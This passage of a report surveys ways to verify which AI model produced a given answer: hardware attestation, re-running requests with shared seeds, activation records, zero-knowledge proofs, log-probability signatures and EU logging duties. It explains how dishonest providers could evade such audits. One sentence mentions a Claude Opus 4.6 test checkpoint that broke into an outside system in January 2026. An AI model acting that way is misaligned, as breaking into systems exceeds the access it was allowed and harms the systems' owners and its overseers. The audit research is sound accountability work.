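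Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on Nvidia's B200 chips with and without confidential computing. The protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% when they configured the software well, and by 30–40% with standard settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the small slowdown with well-configured software supports Cai and colleagues' preference for hardware over tests of outputs.

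The customer has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. Nvidia's older H100 encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The newer B100 encrypts both. According to noze, Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection. This is a serious gap when the suspect is the provider, which may have the machines in its own building. Song adds that this kind of attestation works only on particular GPUs, not on other AI chips such as TPUs and Trainium.

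### Running the request again

An auditor who has the weights can feed the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the copy can process all the tokens in parallel. But the auditor can't demand an exact match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even with greedy decoding.

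Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses the random seed. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise g_i to each token's score z_i and picking the highest total:

u_i = z_i + T × g_i,

where T is the temperature. An auditor with the same seed can reproduce the noise, so only small numerical differences should remain. Suppose the auditor's totals are 3.40 for "large", 3.35 for "big" and 0.40 for "tiny". If the provider returned "big", the gap of 0.05 could be ordinary rounding. If it returned "tiny", the gap of 3.00 would need another explanation. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with gaps from honest servers.

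Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of the tokens from honest servers matched exactly. Token-DiFR almost perfectly distinguished 4-bit copies of a model from the original within 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the subtler change of storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision. For the largest model, normal differences between GPU types could hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

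Other methods compare activations, the numbers that a model computes while producing an answer. The provider saves a compact record of them with each answer, and the auditor recomputes it. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores less than a thousandth of the full data and reports detecting changes of model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold failed to detect small deviations such as quantization, so the perfect score may not hold for other models and hardware. Their version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work done by untrusted computers during model training. The system could check answers at random and withhold payment for bad ones, which gave the computers' owners a reason to do all the work honestly.

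A matching activation record doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could take text from anywhere, run the named model over it and save the resulting activations. This would take as much computation as the honest process, so it makes little sense as a way to save money, but it could help someone blame a model for a particular text. Fixing the sampling seed in advance makes this much harder, because sampling from the model with that seed would have to produce nearly every token of the text.

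All these checks require the model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer or someone it trusts can do them. Customers can check open-weight models at temperature 0 without a shared seed, but a dishonest provider could use the genuine model for those requests and a different model for all others.

### Mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof lets someone check the calculation without the weights. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and a random test can check a product cheaply. If a provider claims that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

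A(Br) = Cr.

A verifier can check a claimed matrix product C = AB by picking a random vector r and testing whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, and each entry of r is chosen uniformly from 0 to p − 1, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Real systems use more elaborate random tests that don't require the verifier to hold the matrices. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, and each proof refers to it. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim.

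These proofs have become much faster. Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate calculation for each token, but a prover can process the finished text in one pass. Solberg (2026) used this approach in *Sable* to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg and Song both describe, works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion.

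| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest full test | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Proving time | 41–50 times the model's own calculation | 71–93 times what a normal server needs to read the text | 450 seconds |
| Proof size | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB | 8 MiB |
| Hides the weights? | No | Yes | Designed to |
| What it checks | Every token, the random draws and the stopping point | By default, one greedy token | A random sample of the calculation |

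Sable and FlashProve prove computations by versions of the models that use only whole numbers, because ordinary servers round differently from one run to the next. The provider must serve that version to customers. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If each position were independent, ten tokens in a row would match about 23% of the time. A provider that served the original model therefore usually couldn't prove an answer after a customer complained. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the conversion did little harm to the quality of their answers.

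Sable suits only open-weight models, because each proof leaks a few weights and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. FlashProve hides the weights but checks less. Its optional mode tests every token of an answer against a looser rule, but it doesn't check random sampling, and an answer the provider cut short would pass as complete.

Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to work with closed models on ordinary servers, without a whole-number version. It saves effort by proving only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong and the proof checks k pieces, the chance that every check misses the problem is

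(1 − σ)^k.

With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, a cheating provider has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing, which is low enough to protect against an enormous number of retries. Catching a provider that replaces 10% of the tokens as reliably takes 691 checks. At the default σ of 0.5, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and always pass. Song accepts this because the provider would have to keep both models running, which limits its savings. However, changing only a few words might be enough to make a thirty-word tip false.

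Providers can also commit to a calculation immediately and prove it only if someone asks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a full calculation by Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a complete proof. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its commitments add 0.97% to the provider's computing time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies the idea to models with up to 70 billion parameters. It commits to the values between layers and proves a sample of the layers, though the largest test needed about 387 GB of memory.

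In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests that look like a normal customer's, waits for the answers and then demands proof. The provider has already committed to its calculations, which takes about 1 KB of storage per token, so it can't switch to the genuine model after learning who asked. If a provider uses a substitute model for 10% of its answers, and auditing any of those answers exposes the substitution, 30 audits would catch at least one about 96% of the time.

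### Signatures in log probabilities

Log probabilities can identify a model without any preparation by the provider. Near the end of its calculation, a model scales a list of numbers to a fixed length, which places the list on the surface of a sphere. Its final layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the exact shape of this ellipse as the model's signature.

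Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the final layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2. Every genuine output (a, b) then satisfies

(a / 3)² + (b / 2)² = 1.

Suppose a model's outputs all lie on the ellipse x²/9 + y²/4 = 1. The output (1.8, 1.6) passes, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The output (2, 1) gives about 0.69, so it came from a different source. In tests on four open-weight models, outputs were closer to the true source's ellipse than to any other model's by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it, which makes it far more specific than a text classifier.

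To forge the signature, an outsider would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. For a list of d numbers, that takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, or 8.4 million for Llama 3 8B. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs from a 70-billion-parameter model could cost more than $16 million. They also estimate that fitting the ellipse would take thousands of years with their method, though they can't rule out a faster one.

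One proposal is for providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party, which could check the log probabilities if a provider denied producing a harmful answer. But anyone who knows the ellipse can also create points on it, so the third party could forge evidence. A forger without the ellipse could collect genuine log probabilities from many requests and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out a new text. Each step would pass the test, although the model never wrote the text.

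In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) identify a model using only the order in which it ranks its possible next tokens. This works because any given model is unable to produce most orders. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings they had collected from the original. They prove that finding weights to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They leave open whether someone could fake an individual ranking without finding the weights.

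Few services reveal enough to use either signature. Of the eleven providers Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four returned no log probabilities and none returned more than the top 20 at each step. In one test, distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from its Instruct version required the top 2,481 tokens.

### Connecting the proof to the disputed text

A proof covers an exact prompt and an exact answer. If someone changes one word before posting the answer, its hash no longer matches, even though the model wrote nearly all of it. The provider could show the edit only if it had saved the full text, not just hashes.

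A valid proof also doesn't show that a particular run caused an event. Song's proofs, for example, establish that the provider holds a calculation that follows the rules, but not which machine performed it or when. Anyone with an open-weight model could generate a threatening letter today and prove that the model can produce it, but that wouldn't show that the model wrote an identical letter last year. A receipt from the time would connect the earlier letter to a particular run if it included the sender's account and a hash of the text.

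Hidden instructions can also keep a customer from checking a proof. Under Sable's rules, the customer must receive the whole input, including any system prompt, because a proof applies only to the exact input it was made for. The owner of a talking toy would rarely get to see that input.

### Logging duties and access to records

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or grade students, but not for every chatbot.

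| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of the system | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider of the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

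Article 12 requires logs to record events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, which could include a change of model, but it doesn't explicitly require them to name the model version. The provider must state the system's version in its technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years. However, as under California's law, that version may refer to a whole product. The provider of a hiring tool may also not be the company that developed the model inside it, and the tool's logs may contain only the model name that the developer's service returned.

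Authorities that give reasons can require a provider of a high-risk system to hand over logs under its control. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules also cover software. They let a court order a company to disclose evidence once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. In American lawsuits, the parties can demand records from each other and subpoena them from outsiders. In a copyright case involving the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Such orders don't help if the provider has already deleted the logs.

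### Retired checkpoints

Nobody can run a retired model unless someone has kept its weights. Without them, the name and hash in a log would still identify the checkpoint, but an expert couldn't test whether it tends to produce the disputed answer. Closely reproducing the original run also requires the old configuration, the software and preferably the same type of chip, since Token-DiFR worked best when the auditor's setup matched the provider's.

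Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of models that it has publicly released or that are in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. An early test version, like the Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint that broke into an outside system in January 2026, might not be covered. Keeping the weights also doesn't give outsiders access to them. A court could order access for an expert, but the provider might have to rebuild a service it had shut down months earlier.

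A deployer that uses an open-weight model can save the weights and software with its logs, so a later investigator doesn't depend on the developer.

### Privacy, secrecy and self-interest

Full logs can contain medical questions, private letters and company secrets, and keeping them longer gives thieves and litigants more to obtain. To reduce this risk, the provider can delete the text and keep only a hash, while the customer keeps the text and reveals it only in a dispute. But this fails if the customer loses the text or has a reason to hide it, and a person harmed by someone else's agent may never have had the text. For high-risk uses, the provider may be justified in keeping the full text for a fixed period, encrypting it and recording every access.

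A provider can commit cryptographically to its weights and system prompt without publishing them, so secrecy is less of a reason to keep no records. The provider can then show the records to a court's expert or, where the extra computation is acceptable, supply a zero-knowledge proof.

A provider's self-interest is harder to deal with. Providers' own records revealed the false police tip and the Medicare breach, which outsiders might never have traced to a model. But outsiders can't count the incidents that a provider missed or chose not to disclose. A hash published on the day of an answer at least prevents the provider from changing its account after a complaint. Surprise audits can test whether the provider's entries were true when it wrote them, as long as it can't recognise the auditor.
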